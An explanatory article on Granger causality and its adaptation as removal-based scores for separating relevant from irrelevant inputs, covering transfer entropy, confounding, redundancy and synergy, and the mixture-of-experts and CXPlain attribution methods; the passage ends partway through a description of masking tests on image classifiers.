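# Granger causality as a way to separate causal from non-causal parts of a model's input

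## What is Granger causality, and how is it measured?

Granger causality is a statistical notion of cause based on prediction. It applies to time series, which are quantities recorded repeatedly over time, such as monthly unemployment or the activity of a brain region. A series X Granger-causes another series Y if adding the past of X to all other available information improves predictions of Y. Econometricians adopted the idea first, and neuroscientists, biologists and engineers now use it to infer which part of a system influences which when they cannot experiment on it. Machine learning researchers have since compared predictions with and without an input in data that has no time order, to separate the inputs that cause an outcome from those that only accompany it.

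The mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested the idea, and the econometrician Clive Granger turned it into a definition that people could test on data. Granger shared the 2003 Nobel Prize in economics, according to Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, though for separate work on methods for series that share a common trend.

### Granger's definition

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, started from an ideal case. Let U stand for all the information in the universe up to the previous moment, and U − X for the same information without the history of X. Write σ²(Y | U) for the variance of the error that remains when the best possible predictor of Y uses U. Then X causes Y if

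σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X).

Feedback occurs when the inequality also holds with X and Y exchanged.

The definition assumes that a cause comes before its effect and contains information about the effect that is found nowhere else. For the first assumption, Granger relied entirely on the premise that "the future cannot cause the past". A series that duplicates another fails the second, because the other copy remains in U − X and the prediction is as good as before. Granger's 1980 essay, reprinted as *Testing for Causality* (2010), again moves from a general definition to one that researchers can apply.

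The definition requires U, all the information in the universe, which Granger's 1969 paper
 described as its one "completely unreal" part. In practice, researchers replace U with the series they have collected, so every finding of Granger causality is relative to that set. If the set leaves out a third series that drives both X and Y, the test may find what Granger called spurious causality. Granger narrowed the definition further by allowing only linear predictors and judging them by the variance of their errors. He suggested "causality in mean" as a better name for this narrower version.

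### The test, step by step

The practical test compares two regressions. The restricted model predicts Y from its own past alone:

Y(t) = a₀ + a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + error.

The full model adds the past of X:

Y(t) = a₀′ + a₁′Y(t−1) + … + aₚ′Y(t−p) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b_qX(t−q) + error.

Least squares gives the coefficients of each model, and the researcher then compares the two error variances. Suppose the restricted model leaves a residual variance of 4.0 and the full model leaves 3.0. The usual measure of strength, which the econometrician John Geweke introduced in 1982, is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

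F(X→Y) = ln(4.0 / 3.0) = 0.288.

The measure is zero when the past of X doesn't help. It cannot fall below zero, since the full model could set every b to zero and do as well as the restricted one. For the same reason, even an irrelevant series will lower the error a little by luck in a finite sample, so the drop needs a significance test. The standard test, described in Adedayo's *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles* (2025), divides the drop in squared error per added coefficient by the full model's squared error per remaining degree of freedom. With 100 observations, a restricted model of three coefficients and a full model of five, the sums of squared errors in the example are 400 and 300, and the statistic is (100/2) / (300/95) = 15.8. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed about 3.1 only one time in twenty. With 20 observations,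 the same fall in mean squared error from 4.0 to 3.0 gives a statistic of 2.5 against a threshold of about 3.7, so the drop is not significant.

The conditional test also accounts for Z, all the other recorded series. It adds the past of Z to both models and again compares the errors with and without X. The pairwise test is simpler because it leaves Z out. Elvira (2026) notes in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* that the pairwise test is prone to false detections when X and Y share a driver.

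### From prediction error to information

A linear regression can miss real influence. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, judged linear predictors inadequate for discrete data and restated the definition as conditional independence: X does not cause Y if, given the past of Y, the present of Y is independent of the past of X. This covers any kind of dependence, including kinds that measuring squared error would miss. For example, news about one asset may make another asset's price vary more without changing its average, so the best single guess for the price stays the same.

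*Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) tests a neural network that learns which series influence which. In its synthetic test data, causes change only the spread of their effects. The score is the probability that a true link ranks above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The version that minimised squared error scored 0.521, and the version that also predicted the variance scored 1.000. The data were designed to bring out this contrast, but the failure of minimising squared error follows from the mathematics and would occur in real data of the same kind.

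Information theory provides measures that can detect any form of dependence. They are based on entropy, H(Y), which is the uncertainty about Y, calculated as the average value of −log₂ P(Y) and measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

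Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. If Y is a fair coin toss and X is a witness's report that is correct nine times in ten, then I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), measures how much X further reduces uncertainty about Y once Z is known. If X is one witness's report and Z is a second witness's repetition of it, then I(X;Y|Z) = 0, although each report alone provides 0.53 bits of information about Y. Information that both variables carry is called redundant.

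The chain rule relates these quantities: I(X,Z;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z). For example, if X and Z are two fair coin tosses and Y records whether they match, Z alone provides 0 bits of information about Y. X provides 1 bit once Z is known, so the pair provides 1 bit. This information is synergistic, meaning that it is available only when both variables are known.

Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber proposed in 2000, applies conditional mutual information to time series. It is the uncertainty about the present of Y given its own past, minus the uncertainty that remains after adding the past of X:

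T(X→Y) = H(Y(t) | past of Y) − H(Y(t) | past of Y, past of X).

This difference is I(past of X; Y(t) | past of Y) by the definition above, in the notation of *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026). It has the same structure as Granger's test, but uses uncertainty instead of squared error.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that when all the series are jointly Gaussian, Geweke's measure is twice the transfer entropy. A single Gaussian variable with variance σ² has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²) in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. When Y is a single variable, the same formula gives the uncertainty that remains about Y after conditioning, with the residual variance of a linear regression as σ². In the worked example, this uncertainty is ½ ln(2πe × 4.0) = 2.112 nats without X and ½ ln(2πe × 3.0)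 = 1.968 nats with it. The difference of 0.144 nats is the transfer entropy, which is half of Geweke's measure, 0.288. Dividing by ln 2 converts the transfer entropy to 0.21 bits.

The equality does not hold outside the Gaussian case. Barnett and colleagues point out that a nonzero Granger measure still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can be nonzero when the Granger measure is zero, as in the example of the asset whose price only swings more widely. Transfer entropy is also harder to estimate, because it requires whole probability distributions, while regression needs only variances. The simple method of sorting the data into bins often fails to converge on the right answer. In 2009 Barnett and colleagues could find no general theory of how much an estimate would vary by chance. Tsur and colleagues report such a theory for directed information, a close relative of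 transfer entropy, in series that take finitely many values.

### Prediction and intervention

Granger causality differs from what most scientists mean by "cause". *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, by Yuan and Shou, uses the definition that X causes Y if an outside perturbation of X can change Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as do(X = x), which means setting X to x regardless of what normally determines it, while leaving every other mechanism in place. The distribution of Y after the intervention, P(Y | do(X = x)), can differ from P(Y | X = x), its distribution among the cases where X happened to equal x.

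When one variable predicts another without causing it, the reason is usually a confounder, a common cause that makes the two correlate. In Tsur and colleagues' simplest example, X and Y both copy a third variable Z, so observing X is enough to predict Y perfectly, but setting X by hand doesn't change Y.

Time order does not remove the problem, as the numbers from the worked example show. Suppose X is pure noise with variance 4.0 and drives Y one step later: Y(t) = 0.5·X(t−1) + v(t), where the noise v has variance 3.0. The past of Y does not help predict Y, so the restricted model has an error variance of 4.0. Adding the past of X reduces it to 3.0.

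In a second system, X has no effect on Y. A hidden series W drives both, X after one step and Y after two, so that X(t) = W(t−1) + e(t) and Y(t) = W(t−2) + u(t), where W, e and u are independent noise with variance 2.0 each. Yuan and Shou use this pattern of delays as their standard example of a false positive. Y again has variance 4.0, and its own past doesn't help predict it. X(t−1) is a noisy copy of W(t−2), so including it again cuts the error to 3.0. Geweke's measure is therefore 0.288 in both systems. If the noise is Gaussian, the two systems generate exactly the same joint distribution of X and Y, so no statistic computed from those two series could tell them apart. An experiment could, because raising X by two units would raise Y by one unit a step later if X drives Y, but would not change Y if W drives both.

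A researcher who had recorded W would have avoided this mistake. When both regressions include the past of W, the error variance in the confounded system is 2.0 with or without X, so the measure is ln(1) = 0.

Elvira gives the example of breathing, which drives both heart rate and blood pressure. An analyst who measures only heart rate and blood pressure may find that one Granger-causes the other. Elvira distinguishes this from the case of a hidden intermediate step. If heart rate affected blood pressure only through an unmeasured quantity, the test would show a direct link. This would misdescribe the mechanism, but changing heart rate would still change blood pressure.

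### When the test and the intervention agree

The two notions of cause can coincide under certain conditions. Muhammad and colleagues list five for reading their predictive links causally. There must be no hidden confounders. Influences must take time to travel, and real effects must not cancel out exactly. The process must be stationary, with fixed causal links and a limited memory. Finally, every combination of values must be possible, so that no series is an exact function of the others. Elvira adds that the measurements must have no noise, no averaging over time and no skipped observations.

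Under such conditions, observational data can be enough to determine the effect of an intervention. Tsur and colleagues show that, in a system of two processes with nothing hidden, if the whole sequence of X is set from outside, the distribution of Y is the product of the step-by-step predictions of Y from the pasts of X and Y. Eichler and Didelez, in *On Granger causality and the effect of interventions in time series*, connect Granger causality with intervention-based accounts of causality for systems of many series, including cases with successive interventions.

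The conditional test measures only direct influence among the recorded series, so a result of zero from X to Y does not mean that intervening on X would leave Y unchanged. If X drives W and W drives Y, changing X changes Y. But the test conditioned on W gives zero, because the past of W already contains everything the past of X could add to a prediction of Y.

Granger causality also misses causal links when two variables copy each other exactly, as in an example from Yuan and Shou. At every step, each variable takes the other's previous value, so each is the sole cause of the other. But the value of X two steps ago already determines X now, so the past of Y adds nothing to the prediction. The same is true with X and Y swapped, so the test finds no link in either direction.

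Slow sampling can hide a causal link or create a false one. Suppose X retains half its value from one step to the next, Y retains minus half of its own, and X also feeds into Y. Over two steps, X affects Y by two routes, one through the persistence of X and one through the persistence of Y. These effects cancel, so if only every other step is recorded, the coefficient on X is zero. Measurement noise can make an indirect cause look direct. If X affects Y only through W, a noisy record of W loses information that X still holds, so X helps predict Y even when the record of W is included.

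The absence of hidden confounders is the hardest of these conditions to defend, because refuting it would require data that nobody collected. Muhammad and colleagues tested what happens when it is violated. Hidden common causes inflated the scores between the affected series in linear test systems, but had little effect in a standard chaotic one. The effect evidently varies from system to system, so it is hard to judge without knowing which kind of system is being studied.

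### Two recent re-examinations

Adedayo asked whether a causal reading would be safer under a rule that accepts a link only when it passes both the pairwise and the conditional test. The pairwise test gives wrong results for chains and common causes, and conditioning on the middle variable corrects both. But conditioning creates a different error when that variable is a collider, meaning that two others both influence it. In the matching coins example, X and Z are independent, but anyone who learns whether they match can infer one from the other. A conditional test may therefore report a link between two unrelated causes of a shared effect, which the pairwise test would correctly reject.

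The rule should remove some false links, but it will also discard any cause that works only in combination with others. In the coin example, X and Y are independent as a pair, even though X helps to determine Y. The rule also doesn't help with hidden confounders, because its justification depends on every relevant variable being recorded. The series W from the earlier example would make X pass both tests.

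The other re-examination concerns size. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, compared the Granger measure with what they call the operator response: how strongly the next value of Y reacts, relative to its noise, when X fluctuates by a typical amount. They measured Granger causality as the relative rise in error variance when X is left out, which is (4.0 − 3.0)/3.0 = 0.33 in the worked example. For a linear system in which X drives Y and Y does not drive X, they proved that

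Granger measure = operator response × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y at the same moment. The shortfall arises because the restricted model still contains Y. Whatever part of X one can predict from Y, the restricted model picks up through its coefficient on Y, and X gets credit only for the rest. In the worked example ρ is zero and nothing goes missing. With ρ = 0.8, the measure would miss 64% of the response.

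Conditioning on more series can only widen the gap. In resting-state brain scans of ten people, covering 80 regions, Cattafesta and colleagues found the Granger measure 39.4% below the operator response when they conditioned on the receiving regions alone, and 73.0% below it when they also conditioned on all the others. They calculated the response from a linear model of the same scans, without stimulating any brain region, so the 73.0% compares two quantities from one model and does not test the Granger measure against a known causal effect. The algebra still holds. Conditioning on many variables is the main protection against confounders, but it also shrinks the measure for real influences. The size of a Granger measure is therefore a poor guide to how much an intervention would achieve, even where the link is real.

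### Graph neural networks and autoencoders

Granger saw little use in discussing causality without considering time. But the machine learning methods that borrowed his comparison leave time out, and many of them involve one or both of two kinds of neural network.

A graph neural network takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges between them, such as the atoms of a molecule and its chemical bonds. Each layer updates the numbers attached to a node by combining them with the numbers of its neighbours. After three layers, a node's numbers can depend on anything within three steps of it.

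An autoencoder consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder compresses an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called a representation, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the input from that list. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a probability distribution over such lists instead of a single list. New examples can then be generated by sampling a list and passing it through the decoder.

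## What remains of the test when the data have no time order?

A table of hospital patients might have one row per person, with measurements X₁ to Xₚ and a label Y, such as a diagnosis, but no past values of X or Y. The static Granger test keeps only the comparison from Granger's definition, which is whether input Xᵢ improves the prediction of Y when the predictor already has all the other inputs. A researcher measures the error of the best predictor that uses every input, then that of the best predictor that uses every input except Xᵢ. The increase in error is the removal score of Xᵢ.

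Granger relied on time order to determine the direction of influence. The static version only checks whether Xᵢ and Y are dependent given the other inputs. This dependence is symmetric, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish a cause of Y from an effect of Y.

### From prediction loss to information

Some methods built on the static test compare prediction errors, and others use conditional mutual information. Under ideal conditions they measure the same quantity.

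The link comes from logarithmic loss, also called cross-entropy, the usual way to score models that output probabilities. If a model gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, its loss is −log₂ q bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits for 0.9, and infinite for zero.

Suppose that, given the inputs, rain has a true probability of 0.9. A forecaster who says 0.9 has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits, which is exactly the entropy of the outcome. An overconfident forecaster who says 0.99 has an average loss of 0.68 bits. No forecast does better than the true probability, so the smallest possible average loss is the conditional entropy of Y given the inputs. Withholding Xᵢ from the best predictor therefore raises the average loss by

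H(Y | rest) − H(Y | all) = I(Xᵢ; Y | rest).

Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023) proved this equality in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* and used it to build a system that chooses which measurement to take next, such as which test to order for a patient. One network learns to predict Y from any subset of the inputs, and a second learns to predict how much each further input would reduce the first network's loss. If both networks were perfect, the second would output the conditional mutual information. This method avoids modeling the distribution of the inputs, which is often the hardest part of estimating conditional mutual information.

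If squared error replaces logarithmic loss, the same argument gives the average fall in the variance of Y, which is Granger's original criterion without the time index. As before, this criterion misses inputs that change only the spread of Y. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that with the best predictors, a nonzero score implies dependence under either loss, but a zero score implies independence only under logarithmic loss.

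Real predictors are never perfect. The overconfident forecaster's extra 0.21 bits are an example of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average penalty for using the wrong probabilities. Gadgil and colleagues show that a measured score equals the conditional mutual information, plus the penalty of the predictor without Xᵢ, minus the penalty of the predictor with it. The score can therefore be too high or too low. If Xᵢ is useless and the penalties are 0.05 bits without it and 0.02 bits with it, Xᵢ scores 0.03 bits. Swapping the penalties gives −0.03 bits, although conditional mutual information can never be negative.

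### Redundancy and synergy

If Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and X₁ and X₂ are both copies of it, either input alone predicts Y perfectly. Withholding one loses no information because the other remains, so each scores 0. A researcher who discarded every input with a score of 0 would discard both and lose the full 1 bit of information about Y.

The second example is the matching coins again, written as an exclusive-or. X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Withholding either input makes the other useless for predicting Y, so each scores 1 bit. The scores add up to 2 bits, although Y contains only 1.

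Most data lie between these extremes. Suppose two witnesses independently report a coin toss, and each is correct nine times in ten. The table gives the information about Y in bits.

| Inputs | Either input alone | Removal score of each | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two bits whose exclusive-or is Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two independent witnesses | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.74 |

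The copies show pure redundancy, and the exclusive-or shows pure synergy. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, relate the two through a scheme called the partial information decomposition. It divides what two inputs tell us about Y into a redundant part R, a synergistic part S, and the parts U₁ and U₂ that are unique to each input:

I(X₁,X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

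I(X₁; Y | X₂) = U₁ + S.

The removal score, the last of these, leaves out the redundant information and includes all the synergistic information. Subtracting the second line from the third gives S − R, which is −1 bit for the copies, +1 bit for the exclusive-or and −0.32 bits for the witnesses. The witnesses' reports are therefore more redundant than synergistic, but the equations do not determine R and S separately, because there are four unknowns and only three independent measurements. James and colleagues noted that no measure of unique information had been widely accepted.

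Their main target was transfer entropy. They took a series X of fair coin tosses and a series Y in which each value is the exclusive-or of the previous values of X and Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit per step, but this bit comes from the pasts of X and Y together, since neither predicts the next value of Y alone. It is attributed to X only because the past of X is added after the past of Y, and the reverse order would attribute it to Y. In a second example, X and Y jointly determine a third series Z by exclusive-or. The transfer entropy from each to Z is zero, which misses a real influence, while the version that conditions on the other series assigns the full bit to each.

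James and colleagues trace the error to reading "given Z" as "with the influence of Z removed". Conditioning can increase the information that two variables share, which removal alone could not do. In the exclusive-or example, it raises that information from 0 to 1 bit. They accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and reject only its interpretation as flow. Their objection also applies to removal scores, but it casts more doubt on the scores' size than on their sign. If Y is computed from X₁ and X₂, then X₁ influences Y, and a positive score is correct. It would be wrong, however, to say that X₁ supplied one bit and X₂ supplied another.

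A later measure, intrinsic transfer entropy, excludes synergy. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) computes both intrinsic and ordinary transfer entropy, and treats agreement between them as a sign that synergy is absent.

### Strong relevance

Machine learning researchers also reached the static test, while looking for ways to discard useless inputs. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, found that existing definitions of a relevant input gave odd results. They proposed two degrees of relevance, which Kohavi and John (1997) developed in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*. An input is strongly relevant if dropping it from the full set of inputs changes the conditional probability of Y for some combination of values that can occur. An input is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but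 adding it to some subset of the other inputs changes the conditional probability of Y. Any other input is irrelevant.

Strong relevance is the same criterion as the static Granger test. Yu, Liu and Li (2018) explain in *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* that an input is strongly relevant exactly when its conditional mutual information with the label, given all the other inputs, is above zero.

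Kohavi and John's main example has five binary inputs. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, X₅ is always the opposite of X₃, and Y is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂. X₁ is strongly relevant and scores 1 bit. X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, because a predictor needs one of them but not both. X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. Every input except X₁ scores 0, so the removal score cannot distinguish a replaceable input from a worthless one. The same problem arises in ordinary data, where programmers often encode a category such as colour as one yes-or-no input per colour. Each input follows from the others, so each scores 0 even if colour matters a great deal.

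The choice of error measure also matters here. Suppose one witness is right nine times in ten and a second, independent witness is right six times in ten. The second witness's report should never change the best guess, so adding it leaves accuracy at 90%. But it does change the probabilities, and it lowers the expected logarithmic loss by 0.01 bits. The report is strongly relevant by the formal definition, yet a test based on accuracy would miss it.

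Relevance is a property of the data, so a relevant input may be of no use to a particular learning algorithm. Kohavi and John give the example of a label that is 1 if X₃ is 1 or if X₁ and X₂ are both 1. All three inputs are strongly relevant. But an algorithm limited to rules of the form "this and that" does best by using X₃ alone, which is right 87.5% of the time, so withholding X₁ doesn't reduce its accuracy. Conversely, an input that always equals 1 carries no information, but a simple linear classifier with no adjustable threshold may need it to work.

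Removing inputs has a practical advantage over adding them one at a time because it can find synergy. John and colleagues tested both strategies on a label that records whether five bits contain an odd or even number of ones, with five random bits added to the inputs. Starting with all ten inputs and removing them step by step cut a decision-tree learner's error from 50%, no better than guessing, to 0%. Starting with no inputs is much harder because none of the five relevant bits helps until the other four are present.

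### Masking an input without retraining

A researcher can estimate the score properly by training a second model without Xᵢ and comparing its error with the original's. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts it with methods that score inputs without retraining the model, such as the widely used SHAP. Under squared error, the LOCO score approaches its true value if both models approach the best possible predictors.

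Retraining once for every input takes a lot of computation, so many methods keep the trained model and replace Xᵢ with zero, its average, or a value from another row. The equality with conditional mutual information then fails. H(Y | rest) is the loss of the best predictor that lacks Xᵢ, but a model trained with Xᵢ processes the substitute as if it were a real measurement. Its masked loss is H(Y | rest) plus a penalty for the wrong probabilities this produces. If the original model is perfect, the score equals the conditional mutual information plus this penalty, so it can be too high but never too low.

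In the exclusive-or example, the penalty is infinite, whereas the correct score is 1 bit. A perfect model that receives zero in place of X₁ predicts with complete confidence that Y equals X₂, and is wrong half the time. Ewald and colleagues get the same infinite result by shuffling X₁ between rows.

An input unrelated to Y can also score high when a model is masked. In another of Ewald and colleagues' examples, X₁ and X₂ are identical, Y is independent of both, and the model predicts X₁ − X₂. That prediction is always zero, which is the best possible, with a squared error of 1. Shuffling X₁ breaks the match between the two inputs and raises the error to 3, so X₁ scores 2. A linear model also learned such a term in training. Ewald and colleagues trained it on simulated data in which X₂ was a near-copy of X₁ and both were unrelated to the label, and the model included the term 0.36X₁ − 0.36X₂.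 Shuffling then made both inputs look important.

A researcher can get the right answer from a fixed model by averaging its predictions over all the values Xᵢ could take, weighted by how likely each is given the other inputs, instead of inserting one substitute. For the exclusive-or, this gives a 50% chance of each outcome and a loss of 1 bit. For the two copies, the remaining copy determines the missing one, so the prediction does not change and the score is 0. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds that such scores have an exact meaning in information theory only under this averaging, and that their links to the true label also require the model to be optimal. These probabilities are hard to estimate, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that any errors in the estimate carry over into the scores.

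### Explaining a model and explaining the world

So far Y has been the true label. Many researchers instead want to know what drives a model's output, Ŷ, and an input's score can depend on which target they choose. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are copies of Y, and a trained model uses only X₁. Retraining without each input in turn correctly gives both a score of 0 for Y, since either can replace the other. If the target is Ŷ, masking each input in the trained model correctly gives X₁ a large score and X₂ a score of 0.

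Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither choice is better in general. They found that one worked better for credit scoring and the other for biological discovery. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the lender's model responds to, while a biologist studying a disease has little interest in the quirks of one model.

The case for a causal reading is much stronger when the target is the model. Schwab and Karlen (2019), whose *CXPlain* method trains a second model to predict removal scores, noted that Granger's definition assumes that the data include every relevant variable and that the cause comes before the effect. Observational data cannot confirm either assumption in general. For a model, both hold by construction, because its inputs always precede its output and, on deterministic hardware and software, nothing else affects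 that output.

This argument is sound but incomplete, because Granger also required a cause to contain information found nowhere else, and copied inputs still violate that requirement. For the model that reads only X₁, a purely observational test would find that X₁ adds nothing to a prediction of Ŷ once X₂ is available, even though X₁ is the only cause of Ŷ. Masking succeeds because it is an intervention that sets X₁ to a new value and runs the model again. The resulting mismatched inputs make masking informative about the model, although they also make it a poor estimate of conditional mutual information. The model may also behave strangely on combinations that never occur in practice.

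Schwab and Karlen's formula also doesn't match their argument, because the argument is about the model's output and the formula measures the model's error against the true label. Suppose the true value is 10, and the model predicts 12 with all its inputs and 8 when one of them is masked. The squared error is 4 both times, so the input scores 0 even though masking it changed the output by 4. The score measures how much an input contributed to accuracy, which can differ from how much it influenced the output.

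When the target is the label, neither assumption is guaranteed. A symptom in a patient's record may have appeared after the disease began, and the record may omit a common cause. Schwab and Karlen warn that their scores do not indicate causal relationships in the real world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly warns that most methods that divide a prediction among its inputs measure association, and that the assumptions that would make them causal are rarely stated.

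In the exclusive-or example, the relationship is the same whichever of the three variables is the result. Suppose Y and X₁ are independent coin tosses and X₂ records whether they differ. The data look the same as when Y was the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂, and X₁ again scores 1 bit. But turning over the coin X₁ would now change X₂ but not Y.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when changing a model's input reveals a cause of the label. Their measure is the average change in the predicted probability of Y when one input switches from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. This average is nonzero for every direct cause of Y and for no other input if four conditions hold: no relevant variable is missing, no input is an effect of Y, the model has learned the true probabilities, and every independence in the data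 reflects the causal structure instead of a coincidence. The second condition rules out the coin example, where X₂ is an effect of Y. The fourth rules out the original exclusive-or, where switching X₁ raises Y in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so the average is zero even though X₁ is a cause of Y.

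## How is the test used to score the inputs of a trained model?

The static Granger test compares a predictor's error when it has all the inputs with its error when one is removed. A team at ETH Zurich developed two ways to make this comparison with neural networks. The first builds it into the network that makes the predictions, and the second, CXPlain, applies it to an already trained model. Both give scores for single cases, such as one patient, while conditional mutual information is an average over all cases.

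### One expert per input

Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, started with networks that use attention, which compute a weight for each input and rely more on the inputs with larger weights. Ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so these weights may not reflect how much each input contributes, even though they look like importance scores.

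In their design, each input, or each group of related inputs, has its own small network, called an expert. Expert i sees only input xᵢ. It produces a contribution cᵢ to the prediction and a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that summarises the input. Gating networks, one per expert, read the hidden states and contributions of all the experts and compute attention weights a₁ to aₚ, which are positive and sum to 1. The prediction is

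Ŷ = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₚcₚ.

The method applies the Granger test using p + 1 auxiliary predictors, which train at the same time. One predicts the label from the hidden states of all the experts, and each of the others leaves out one expert. The removal score of xᵢ is the error of the predictor without expert i minus the error of the predictor with all the experts. The method is closer to retraining than to masking in this respect, because each predictor learns to work without its missing expert and never has to process a masked input.

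Dividing each removal score by the sum of all the scores gives the target weights. Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, and its error is 0.10 with both, 0.40 without A and 0.20 without B. The removal scores are 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, which sum to 0.40, so the target weights are 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for A and 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 for B.

Training then adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, when the attention weights differ from these targets. If the weights were 0.60 and 0.40, the penalty would be

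0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.60) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.40) = 0.07 bits.

The penalty falls to zero when the weights and targets match. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the ordinary prediction error, so a researcher can adjust the weighting to choose how much accuracy to risk for better scores.

Schwab and colleagues argue that the weights can be read as importance because each contribution depends on only one input. But the gating networks receive every input, so a status light that shows whether a thermometer works could, regardless of its own weight, affect the prediction by changing the thermometer's weight. An attention weight also doesn't measure an input's share of the prediction. If two inputs have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and contributions of 1 and 9, the prediction is 0.75 + 2.25 = 3, and the input with the smaller weight supplies three quarters of it.

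### Tests on prescriptions and cancer genes

One experiment predicted the next month's demand for prescription items at medical practices in England. The network had six experts, one each for past demand, online searches, weather, demographics, the economy and the labour market. On 1,891 practices that the network had not seen in training, the squared correlation (r²) between the attention weights and their targets, the removal scores, was 0.84. Without the Granger penalty it was 0.19, so the penalty clearly makes attention follow the removal scores. The correlation does not test whether the removal scores themselves are right, because they are the standard of comparison.

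The penalty slightly reduced accuracy here. The average percentage error was 33.85% with it and 33.08% without it, compared with 32.79% for a standard recurrent network.

In a second experiment, Schwab and colleagues trained networks to distinguish five types of cancer using the activity of 100 genes in 801 people. They then searched the medical literature for support for the ten links between a gene and a cancer type that each method scored highest. They found support for all ten links from the network with the Granger penalty, but for only two from the network without it.

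This contrast is stronger evidence that plain attention failed than that the Granger penalty succeeded. Without the penalty, attention settled on a single gene for each cancer, so only five genes scored above zero. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, also had 10 supported links out of 10. SHAP had 8, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the way a prediction responds to small changes in one case. However, the random forest gives only average scores for the whole dataset, while the mixture of experts scores each patient separately.

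Support in the literature is also a weak standard. The count would mean more if it were compared with the number of supported links among ten randomly chosen genes. The five cancers arise in different organs, so a gene could distinguish them because, for example, it is active in healthy kidney tissue, even if it plays no part in the disease.

The mixture with the penalty misclassified 2.16% of test patients on average, compared with 1.10% for a plain network. With 161 test patients, that is about 3.5 errors instead of 1.8. The mixture without the penalty misclassified 4.86%. The Granger penalty therefore improved the mixture's accuracy in this experiment, probably by preventing the collapse, although it had slightly reduced accuracy on the prescription data. The plain network was the most accurate in both cases, so the accuracy lost in obtaining the scores was mainly due to the restrictive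 design.

### Explaining a finished model

To use a mixture of experts, a researcher must build the model around it from the start. CXPlain, which Schwab and Karlen published a year later, works with any trained model. The researcher runs the model on N training cases with known labels, once with all p inputs and once with each input masked. This takes N(p + 1) runs, or 21,000 for 1,000 cases with 20 inputs. The researcher then divides each input's rise in loss by the sum of the rises to get its share, as before. For large images, Schwab and Karlen recommend masking blocks of neighbouring pixels, because masking a single pixel rarely changes the output.

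A second model, the explainer, then learns to predict these shares from the original inputs. The explainer is needed because removal scores depend on the true label, which is unknown for a new case. It also takes only one run per case instead of p + 1. Schwab and Karlen note that a researcher who has the labels can skip the explainer and use the measured shares.

The uncertainty in the scores was estimated with the bootstrap. An explainer was trained on N cases drawn at random from the training set, with repeats allowed, and this was done many times to produce a collection of explainers whose scores differ somewhat. The reported score is the median, and the range containing the middle 90% of the scores shows the uncertainty.

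On 100 unseen images of digits, wider ranges tended to accompany larger errors in how the explainers ranked pixels. This correlation was significant with as few as five explainers and improved with more. But the ranges cover only one source of error. All the explainers learn from the same masked losses, so if masking gives misleading scores, the ranges can be narrow even though the scores are wrong.

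### The masking tests

Schwab and Karlen compared CXPlain with other methods on two image classifiers. One told handwritten 8s from 3s with 99.85% accuracy, and the other told gorillas from zebras in photographs with 96.73% accuracy. For each of 100 test images, every method ranked the pixels by importance. The researchers then masked the top 10% of pixels in the digits, or the top 30% in the photographs, and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell.

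They measured confidence in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.50, the log odds fall by 4.6. A larger fall suggests that the method found pixels that mattered more to the classification.

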